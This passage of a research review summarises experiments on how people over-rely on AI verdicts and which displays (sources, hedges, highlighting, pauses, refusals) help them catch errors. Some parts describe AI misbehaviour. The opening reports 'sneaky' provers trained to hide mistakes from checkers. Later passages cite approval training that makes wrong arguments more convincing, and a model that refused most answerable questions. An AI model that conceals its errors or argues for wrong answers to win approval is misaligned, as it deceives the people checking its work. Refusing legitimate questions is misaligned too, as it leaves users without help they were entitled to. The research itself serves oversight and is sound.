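Checkers caught fewer sneaky solutions as training went on, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot test with design flaws. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model given different instructions, so the training that makes good solutions clear also teaches the model to hide mistakes. The researchers suggest using the sneaky solutions to train other models to find errors.

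The method worked when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier ten times weaker made the training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that people found hard to check. Training also needed problems with known answers, which many intelligence assessments lack. Analysts usually have longer than the checkers' 45 seconds, so they might be able to follow solutions that the checkers could not.

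### A careful assistant and an overconfident one

Deliberately changing a model's behaviour may affect people less than one would expect. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) describes an experiment in which 991 people forecast the answers to six questions with access to an AI assistant. One group had an assistant designed to reason like a "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional record of predicting events. Another had one designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often events of a given kind happen). A control group had a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions.

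Both of the advanced assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group. One question had a very large influence on the results. Without it, the careful assistant's advantage over the control was 41% and the overconfident one's was 29%. The researchers made that comparison after seeing the data, so it needs a new test.

People may have done well with the overconfident assistant because they discounted its exaggerations, which would be a kind of correct rejection, or because its forecasts were good enough to help even those who copied them. Distinguishing these explanations requires the forecast each person made before seeing the advice, in addition to their final accuracy.

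The gain is also hard to interpret because the control group's assistant was less advanced and did not give a number, and no group worked without AI. The experiment shows that people forecast better with either advanced assistant than with the weaker one, but not that the careful design made errors easier to reject.

### Comparing the risk from different models

Few studies estimate how much people will over-rely on one model compared with another. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) did so for three released models in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They asked each model thousands of multiple-choice exam questions in several languages and had it state how sure it was. They then counted how often the model was wrong when it expressed strong certainty, with phrases such as "I am 100% sure".

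In a separate experiment, bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair of languages, saw difficult geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer. They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The researchers multiplied the two results:

over-reliance risk = share of confident answers that are wrong × share of confident answers people rely on

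For OpenAI's GPT-4o in English, that is 11.3% × 66.3%, or 7.5%. The other models in the table are two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1.

| Over-reliance risk | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.1, larger | 23.6% | 23.4% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3.1, smaller | 25.2% | 34.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

This is an accepted-error rate for confident answers only. GPT-4o used strong expressions in 42% of its English answers, so these accepted errors would make up about 3% of all its English answers.

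Because participants never saw the answers themselves, Rathi and colleagues used the same reliance figure for all three models in each language. The differences between models therefore come entirely from their error rates, and the table cannot show whether GPT-4o's errors are harder to spot. But they would have to be much harder to spot to change the ranking. Even if people accepted every confident error GPT-4o made in English, they would have to reject more than 70% of the smaller Llama's errors to accept fewer from it than from GPT-4o.

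Differences between languages also depend on how people respond to expressions of doubt. Models expressed doubt more often in Japanese than in English, which might have protected Japanese speakers. But the same participants were more willing to rely on an answer that expressed doubt when it was in Japanese, where such phrases are more routine. A company that tested a model only with its English-speaking analysts could therefore underestimate the risk in its Tokyo office.

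The figures may also understate the risk from models' default outputs. These rarely include a statement of confidence unless someone asks for one, and people tend to rely on answers without one even more than on confidently worded answers.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the models that Wen's and Kirchner's teams trained are no newer. Current models get far fewer questions of this kind wrong, which lowers the first factor in the accepted-error rate. The second factor, the share of wrong answers that analysts accept, is harder to predict. A company choosing between two current models would have to measure both factors with its own analysts and alerts.

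## Do explanations, sources and retrieved passages help?

A company can change what analysts see next to each verdict without replacing its model. Many tools add an explanation, which can expose a flaw in the verdict. For example, the explanation for "benign, scheduled backup" might show that backups run on Sundays but this transfer happened on a Wednesday. An explanation can also make a wrong verdict more convincing, for instance by showing that the transfer was a normal size for a backup.

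How much an analyst should learn from an explanation depends on whether the model explains its right verdicts better than its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief,

odds that the verdict is right after reading a good explanation = odds before reading it × (share of right verdicts with a good explanation / share of wrong verdicts with a good explanation)

Suppose 80% of a model's verdicts are right, and it gives good explanations for 90% of the right verdicts and 75% of the wrong ones. Before the analyst reads an explanation, the odds that a verdict is right are 4 to 1. A good explanation raises them to 4 × 90/75, or 4.8 to 1, so the analyst's confidence should rise from 80% to only 83%. If good explanations are equally common for right and wrong verdicts, they should not change the analyst's confidence.

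### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

An early experiment suggested that explanations influence people much more than this. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge claims, half of them false, that other people had written to be hard to verify. They split the workers into five groups of 16 and gave each group a different kind of help. The passages came from Wikipedia, and GPT-3.5 used them to write explanations that reached the right conclusion 78% of the time.

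| Help with each claim | Claims judged correctly when the explanation was right | Claims judged correctly when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half minutes with passages, and their overall accuracy was almost the same (74% and 73%). But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse with it than with no help. Many said that the explanation had looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. The smaller differences in the table are unreliable because the groups were so small.

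Xu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, also found that a model's wrong labels misled crowd workers. The workers were less confident when they made mistakes by relying on the model, so they may have had doubts that they did not act on.

### Explanations and links compared

A larger experiment separated the effect of explanations from that of sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictitious AI system that was right half the time. The answers had an explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were told not to search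 for themselves, and did not find out during the task which answers were right.

In the table, "accepted" means that a participant's final answer matched Theta's. Sensitivity (d') and criterion (c) are calculated from the published percentages.

| Shown with Theta's answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
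| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. The wrong answers to these questions often sounded more plausible. The table is therefore a poor guide to how often people accept errors in general, but readers can still use it to compare the displays.

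Without links, explanations raised acceptance of correct answers by 11 percentage points (p = 0.002) and of wrong answers by about 5. Links without an explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of correct ones by 6, and these two effects differed significantly (p = 0.002). In signal-detection terms, explanations mainly made people less inclined to reject an answer, right or wrong, while links made them better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

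Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Theta's responses with an explanation but no links averaged 5.52 when the answer was correct and 5.51 when it was wrong. How convincing an explanation seemed was therefore almost no evidence of whether the answer was correct. When the explanations came with links, the gap widened, with averages of 5.99 for correct answers and 5.44 for wrong ones.

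Links alone are not always the best display, because people who also had explanations accepted more of the correct answers. If acceptance rates stayed the same, showing links and explanations together would produce more right answers than links alone whenever the model was right more than about 57% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, links alone would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about seven times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, which could easily be true if the wrong answer caused an analyst to miss a data theft.

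### Most people never opened a link

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but opened none. The benefit of opening a link may be smaller than this gap, because careful people probably open more links. Even those who opened one accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the linked pages were relevant and mostly accurate.

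People may check more when someone is watching. Kim and colleagues had first observed 16 people on video calls as they used ChatGPT, and these participants looked at sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. In 11 cases they answered correctly although ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those they had checked sources.

Some people in the online experiment reacted to whether an answer had links, and 29 said they had rejected answers because there were no sources. Relying on the presence of sources is risky with real tools, because a model can invent citations.

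Participants could also spot some errors in the experiment without opening anything. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share only about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002). The researchers had not added the contradictions deliberately, so other differences between the questions could explain part of the gap.

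In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the most common reason people gave for correctly rejecting a wrong explanation was a contradiction (41%). Contradictions may become rarer. Wen and colleagues found that training a model on people's approval made its arguments more consistent without making its answers more accurate.

### Checking facts extracted from a document

The experiment closest to an analyst's work with documents comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract five facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, from each of three news articles about threatened animals. All 15 answers were correct, so the researchers told the model to write plausible false ones, then edited these to match the true answers in format and detail.

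Researchers recruited 162 American adults online and asked each to mark 15 answers as correct or incorrect. On average, 30% of the answers were false. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third had only a model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer (correct judgments only) | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
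| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| False answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
| True answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the paper's accuracy and acceptance figures, using the average of 30% false answers.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people given explanations and people given passages (p = 0.08), but those given explanations accepted about three times as many false answers and rejected hardly any true ones. Passages would be the better choice for most organisations, unless rejecting a true answer does more harm than accepting a false one.

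The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. In fact, they had instructed the model to justify whatever answer it received. The model sometimes explained why a false answer was wrong anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations, so participants may have rejected some false answers only because they had read that the answers were wrong. The 60% therefore reflects how people respond to explanations meant to justify an answer but presented as an independent check. People might be warier of a tool that openly defends its own answer.

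As in the phishing trial, the planted errors were probably easier to catch than natural ones. One placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada, a mistake anyone with the article could see.

The kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy on simple answers, such as a location or a technology. On answers that combined several pieces of information, such as a list of threats or a summary of the main finding, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations (p = 0.02). They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

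People given explanations accepted far more of the complex answers than either other group. People given passages accepted fewer than those given the full article (p = 0.02), perhaps because they rejected answers they could not confirm from three paragraphs. The researchers call this comparison exploratory, so it needs repeating, but it is relevant to intelligence and business analysts because much of what they read is closer to a summary of findings than to a place name.

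### Leaving out the model's judgment

In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues tested whether people do better when they see what a model found without its conclusion. They compared nine forms of help with no help, using about 72 raters for each. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident. It was right about only 60.5% of these, so its errors had more influence on the results than they would in ordinary use.

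Showing raters the fact-checker's search results and the quotations it had selected from web pages, but not its reasoning or judgment, significantly improved their overall accuracy, from 67.3% without help to 73.3% (p = 0.023). Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right and from 61.5% to 64.0% when it was wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance.

Adding the model's reasoning and judgment raised accuracy further, to 86%, when the fact-checker was right. When it was wrong, the odds that a rater gave the right answer fell by more than half compared with no help (p < 0.001). The published averages imply that accuracy fell from 61.5% to about 45%. Showing the judgment with only a confidence score also lowered those odds, though by less (p = 0.042).

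When raters did not see the fact-checker's judgment, no form of help significantly lowered their accuracy on the sentences the fact-checker got wrong. Showing the judgment alone lowered accuracy on these sentences slightly but not significantly, though a larger study might find real harm. Search results without selected quotations and pairs of opposing arguments made no significant difference whether the fact-checker was right or wrong, so raters may have ignored both.

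It is uncertain whether the quotations help. Even if none of the nine forms had any effect, at least one p-value as low as 0.023 would appear about a fifth of the time. In a later round with more practised raters, the quotations no longer helped. The full display, with judgment and confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). There is therefore stronger evidence that a model's conclusions can mislead people than that its quotations help them.

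### Evidence a person can check

These results suggest a distinction between evidence and argument. A paragraph from an article is the same whether the model's answer is right or wrong, so a reader can check the answer against it. A model's explanation is written to support its answer and changes when the answer does. In all four of the main experiments, people rejected more errors when they had evidence than when they had the model's argument, as expected if this difference matters.

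| | Share of the model's errors judged correctly: comparison group | With evidence only | With the model's argument and conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 49% (no help) | 54% (passages) | 35% |
| Kim and colleagues | 22% (Theta's answer alone) | 32% (links and Theta's answer) | 17% |
| Jain and colleagues | 62% (no help) | 64% (quotations) | about 45% (with quotations) |
| Irons and colleagues | about 74% (full article) | about 81% (passages) | about 40% |

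The percentages cannot be compared across rows because the tasks and comparison groups differ. Only the first and third rows compare people who had evidence with people who had no AI help, and in those experiments people with evidence caught few additional errors. Evidence helped more when the model was right: accuracy rose from 61% to 79% in one experiment and from 71% to 79% in the other. When the model was wrong, the main advantage of evidence over argument was that evidence did not mislead people.

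Arguments did not always lower accuracy. In Google DeepMind's study, reasoning shown without a judgment had no significant negative effect. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who read arguments for both sides, without seeing any passages, judged 56% of claims correctly when the ordinary explanation was wrong. When the ordinary explanation was right, they judged 73% correctly, compared with 87% for people who read that explanation. People seem most likely to be misled when they see a conclusion together with a one-sided case for it.

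Showing evidence next to a wrong explanation does not fully solve the problem. In the same experiment, when the explanation was wrong, people with both passages and an explanation judged 43% of the claims correctly, compared with 54% for people with passages alone. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with links. The analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial could open the raw text of every email but accepted 46% of the false all-clears.

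People also have to look at the evidence. Irons and colleagues replaced participants who repeatedly failed to open the supporting material, so their results show how well passages work for people who read them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most people who were given links never opened one. A company that puts the backup schedule behind a link should expect less improvement than one that displays the relevant line beside the verdict.

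In another experiment, *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked 560 Americans to rate, from 1 to 5, the accuracy of answers to everyday questions. Some answers contained minor or major falsehoods that the researchers had prompted models to write. One group saw three Google results with each answer, another had to run a search and upload a screenshot of the results, and a control group was given neither results nor a search task.

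| Average accuracy rating | Control group | Saw search results | Ran a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor falsehoods | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major falsehoods | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results lowered the ratings of false answers but not of true ones, which again suggests that evidence helps people tell the two apart. People who searched for themselves also rated true answers higher than the other groups did. But answers with minor falsehoods still scored above the middle of the scale, even though about nine in ten sets of search results included a correct answer. The experiment measured ratings, so it does not show how many people would have accepted the false answers. Both groups with search results also rated the model itself lower than the control group did, which gives companies that sell such tools a reason to leave out search results.

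Evidence is also less independent when the model's answer determines which evidence people see. Irons and colleagues selected passages by matching words in the extracted answer, even when that answer was false. In the security company's case, a search based on the verdict "scheduled backup" would probably find the backup schedule, which would show that the verdict is wrong. But the same search might miss a login from an unfamiliar country, which would point to a stolen password. The company could reduce this risk by showing the same kinds of log entries with every alert, such as recent logins and the transfer's destination.

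## Do uncertainty wording, highlighting and forced pauses help?

Evidence doesn't help analysts who never open it, so designers also try to change how analysts read the verdict. The tool can word a doubtful verdict less confidently, colour the parts most likely to be wrong, or make the analyst answer a question before closing the alert.

Uncertainty wording, highlighting and forced pauses could each make analysts warier of every verdict, not just the wrong ones. If a warning leads the night shift to reject more wrong verdicts and just as many more correct ones, the company could have gained much the same benefit by telling analysts to reopen some closed alerts at random.

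### Wording that expresses doubt

People reject more answers when the wording expresses doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 American crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other three groups also saw answers from "AI system A", a fictitious search tool. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and half were wrong. In one of the three groups, every answer began with a plain "Yes" or "No". In another, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in the last, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same.

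People who saw first-person hedges got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% for people who saw only plain answers (p < 0.01). People who saw impersonal hedges got 68% right, an increase over plain answers that could be due to chance. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups, so this is only weak evidence that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. People without AI got 74% right.

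An exploratory analysis looks at right and wrong answers separately. The sensitivity (d') and criterion (c) values in the table are calculated from the published percentages, and a higher c means participants were less ready to reject an answer.

| Answer shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain group | 88.5% | 33.0% | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% | 1.26 | 0.79 |
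| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% | 1.29 | 0.59 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| No AI (same answer reached alone) | 77.9% | 64.7% | 1.15 | 0.20 |

The researchers added hedges at random to right and wrong answers, so a hedge didn't indicate which answers were wrong. As a result, in the first-person group, a hedge made people more likely to reject an answer but no better at telling whether it was right. In the impersonal group, a hedge made people more likely to reject an answer and somewhat worse at telling whether it was right.

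Yet people in the first-person group were better at judging even the unhedged answers than people in the plain group. They may have checked more, since they reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones, compared with 19% in the plain group. This explanation is uncertain, because overall web use did not differ significantly between the groups with AI. The percentages in the table also come from separate statistical models, so comparisons between groups are rough.

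A real tool would try to hedge where it is likely to be wrong. But even if a first-person hedge had appeared on every wrong answer and no right one, participants would have rejected only 52% of the wrong answers, assuming they reacted to hedges as they did in this study. People might take hedges more seriously after learning that hedges usually signal a mistake, but these participants couldn't learn that because the hedges were unrelated to whether an answer was correct.

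Vendors also have a reason to avoid the more effective wording. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the tool in future, scoring 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 in the plain group. Impersonal hedges did not have this effect.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Hedges can point to errors only if something in the model distinguishes its likely mistakes from its other answers. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and researchers can use these to see how much probability the model gave its answer. Users normally see only the text, which may sound equally sure whether that probability was high or low.

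*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information reaches the reader. The researchers showed people a model's answer with an explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the models' default explanations and tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. In the second set, with 179 people, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how much doubt they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

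The researchers then matched the wording to the model's confidence, making it doubtful when confidence was low and assured when it was high. People's estimates came closer to the models' actual accuracy, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

People's improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones matters more than the drop in their average confidence, which a general warning could have achieved just as well. Wording matched to the model's confidence also gave them information that was in the model's probabilities but missing from the default text.

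However, wording matched to the model's probabilities can only be as informative as those probabilities. If the security company's model misreads a log and assigns a high probability to "scheduled backup", matched wording will make the mistake sound certain. The researchers also chose questions that covered the range from low to high confidence, although low confidence was rare in the full set of multiple-choice questions. In ordinary use, most answers would probably have the same confident wording, and readers would learn little from it.

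These experiments measured belief, which can change without changing a decision. An analyst whose confidence in the backup verdict drops from 90% to 65% may still close the alert.

### Colouring the doubtful numbers

Highlighting uses the same probabilities but shows which part of an answer to doubt. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested it on people choosing between pairs of cars. The better car in each pair had more cargo space for its length.

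Their first experiment, with 90 people, had no highlighting. People using a search tool built on GPT-3.5 took about half as long as people using an ordinary search engine and did as well on four easy comparisons. On the fifth, the model tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of the people using the GPT-3.5 tool chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using the search engine. Nobody who received the wrong figure questioned it, and people rated the two tools as equally reliable.

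In the second experiment, 120 people used a tool built on the older GPT-3, whose word probabilities the researchers could read. One group saw plain text. A second saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the remaining measurements in green. On the comparison that contained the error, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53% of the red-only group and 58% of the group that saw both colours. Accuracy on the two easy comparisons was high and similar in all three groups, so the colours did not lead people to reject good answers.

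The red figures worked by prompting people to check the answer again. Among people with highlighting who began by asking the tool for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question when the figures were sound, compared with 15 of 31 when the first answer was likely to contain the error. About half of the second group still did not ask one.

The researchers made the highlighting unusually helpful by giving the model the true measurements for every query except the first one in the final comparison. The error was therefore likely to appear in red, and anyone who asked again got the correct figure. At work, the same model may well repeat its mistake when asked again.

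Nor did they test what happens when the highlighting misses an error. Green may then do harm by reassuring a reader who would otherwise have checked. If people treat missed errors differently from flagged ones,

share of errors caught = share flagged × catch rate when flagged + share missed × catch rate when missed

If we treat the experiment's accuracy figures as catch rates, people catch 26% of errors without colours and 58% of flagged errors with them. If the tool flags half of the errors and people still catch 26% of those it misses, they catch 42% of all errors. But if a green mark stops people from catching any of the errors the tool misses, the tool has to flag at least 45% of errors for people to catch as many as they do without colours.

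Reaching that level could be difficult, because a word's probability shows how likely the model was to choose it over alternatives, not whether it is true. A model could easily give a high probability to a car's cargo space with the seats up, since that is a real figure for the car. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities do not necessarily track correctness and that training on people's preferences can make the mismatch worse. Red marks on correct figures would also waste people's time and might teach them to ignore red.

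### Making people stop and think

Designers can add forced pauses without knowing where the errors are. The pauses interrupt a reader who is about to accept an answer because it looks right. Their record is mixed. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, the pauses reduced over-reliance on an AI's recommendations, but people disliked the versions that worked best.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who describe that result, tried pauses on longer outputs. They had 214 people in Britain and the United States review AI-written plans, and drafts based on those plans, for five writing tasks such as summarizing a news article. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans (a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps), and the error carried over into the draft. After the pause, participants wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the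 error.

One group only clicked "Proceed". A second had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan. A third picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed, and a fourth did both exercises.

People who did the what-if exercise missed the most errors, more even than people who only clicked a button. People who considered assumptions missed the fewest, significantly fewer than the what-if group (p = 0.008), and criticized sound work least often. But none of the three exercises differed significantly from the button. The results therefore suggest that the choice of question matters, but they don't establish that the what-if question did harm or that the assumptions question helped.

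A plausible reason the what-if question backfired is that asking what would happen if a step failed implies that the step belongs in the plan. People who have just explained why a wrong step is critical may be slow to remove it. The assumptions question also had the advantage of giving participants extra information along with the pause, because GPT-4o had written a possible assumption behind each step for them to consider, whereas the what-if questions followed a fixed template.

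An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks contradicts the raw comparison. In it, the odds of accurate feedback after the assumptions question were 0.45 times the odds with the button alone (p = 0.002), which would mean that the question made people's feedback much less accurate. The adjusted analysis also reverses the ranking of the four groups and shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, whereas the raw figures show them doing worse. These reversals would be expected if the analysis had mistakenly modelled the odds of inaccurate feedback. In that case, the assumptions question did lead to more accurate feedback than the button alone, but only rechecking the data could confirm this.

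Participants' opinions are little help in choosing which forced pause to use. They rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce the number of errors they missed.

### Declining to answer

A tool can lower the accepted-error rate by refusing to answer some questions, even if analysts judge the remaining answers no better than before, because they can't accept a wrong verdict they never see. The benefit then depends on how well the model separates its wrong verdicts from its correct ones. Suppose 20 of 100 verdicts are wrong and analysts accept half of those. If the model withholds 25 verdicts at random, accepted errors fall from 10 to 7.5, but analysts also lose 20 correct verdicts. If it withholds 15 wrong verdicts and 10 correct ones, accepted errors fall to 2.5 and analysts lose only those 10 correct verdicts.

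Models do not always decline to answer at the right times. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which the version of Llama 3.1 that made up the fewest answers also refused 57% of the questions that had answers.

Their own experiment examined how people feel about refusals. Each of 599 participants judged 18 responses to everyday questions about subjects such as health, law and finance. Some answers were correct and others contained planted falsehoods. In four of the five groups, the AI also refused to answer some questions, either rarely or often, and with or without a reason. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers. They rated false answers as less accurate, but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals. Giving a reason improved satisfaction with refusals when they were rare, but not when they were frequent.

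A model trained on users' approval would therefore earn more for a false answer than for an honest refusal.

The experiment found no sign that occasional refusals make an AI seem so careful that people stop questioning its other answers. People rated answers from systems that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those from a system that always answered. However, Nahar and colleagues measured satisfaction and perceived accuracy, so their results don't show whether refusals changed how many false answers people would act on. A refusal may also bother an analyst less than it bothers someone chatting with an AI. The night-shift analyst who gets no verdict on the archive transfer has to open the logs, which the wrong verdict would have discouraged.

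### Caution without better judgement

Bo and colleagues directly compared three changes in their experiment with logic questions and jars of beans. One added a sentence telling people to verify the advice. Another highlighted words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability. The third removed the stated answer and left only the reasoning, so people had to work out the model's answer from it.

The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

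| Advice shown | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice refused | Appropriate reliance ratio | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 66% | 44% | 1.17 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Without the stated answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 | 0.53 | −0.06 |

Highlighting raised refusals of wrong advice by 18 percentage points (p = 0.01) and refusals of correct advice by 14 points. The second increase could be due to chance, but the figures suggest that people became more cautious and hardly any better at judging the advice.

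The pattern was stronger for the beans when people had to complete the model's calculation themselves. They moved more than halfway to the advised number 45% of the time, whether the advice was helpful or unhelpful. With unmodified advice, they did so 80% of the time when it was helpful and 61% when it was unhelpful. Many people probably decided that the calculation was not worth the trouble, regardless of whether the advice was good.

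Extra caution can still be worthwhile. If a model is right 90% of the time, and highlighting raises refusals of wrong verdicts by 18 points and of correct verdicts by 14, analysts refuse about seven more correct verdicts for each additional wrong one. A company that fears data theft might accept that. But it could get a similar result by asking analysts to be stricter, without buying a new display.

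The disclaimer is the exception, as it seems to have improved judgement of both correct and wrong advice. Its effect on the appropriate reliance ratio was significant for the logic questions (p = 0.04), but not for the beans. There are reasons to doubt this effect. The same sentence appeared under correct and wrong advice, so it could help only by making people think harder, yet people who saw it spent little more time on the advice than those who didn't. The logic task also used only two questions. With three changes and two tasks, at least one result this strong would turn up about a fifth of the time even if none of the changes worked. People may also stop noticing a sentence that appears under every answer.

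The evidence for improved judgement is stronger for first-person hedges than for impersonal ones. If participants could tell right answers from wrong ones only as well as the plain group did, even the best threshold for rejecting answers would have raised accuracy by only about four points. The impersonal group's advantage was four points, but the first-person group's was nine, which caution alone cannot easily explain. Since the hedges were random and didn't indicate which answers were wrong, the extra improvement presumably came from participants looking things up. A hedge may help much less when an analyst has no time to check.

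The two tests of highlighting differ mainly in what they highlighted. Spatharioti and colleagues made sure that a false measurement was marked in red, and people caught more errors without doing noticeably worse on correct answers. Bo and colleagues marked the words in an argument that were less predictable to the model, including words that had no bearing on whether the conclusion was right, so people could see that the model was uncertain about something but not what to do about it. A fair test for the security company would therefore use the model's own mistakes with whatever marks the tool puts on them, even if it marks a mistaken "scheduled backup" in reassuring green.
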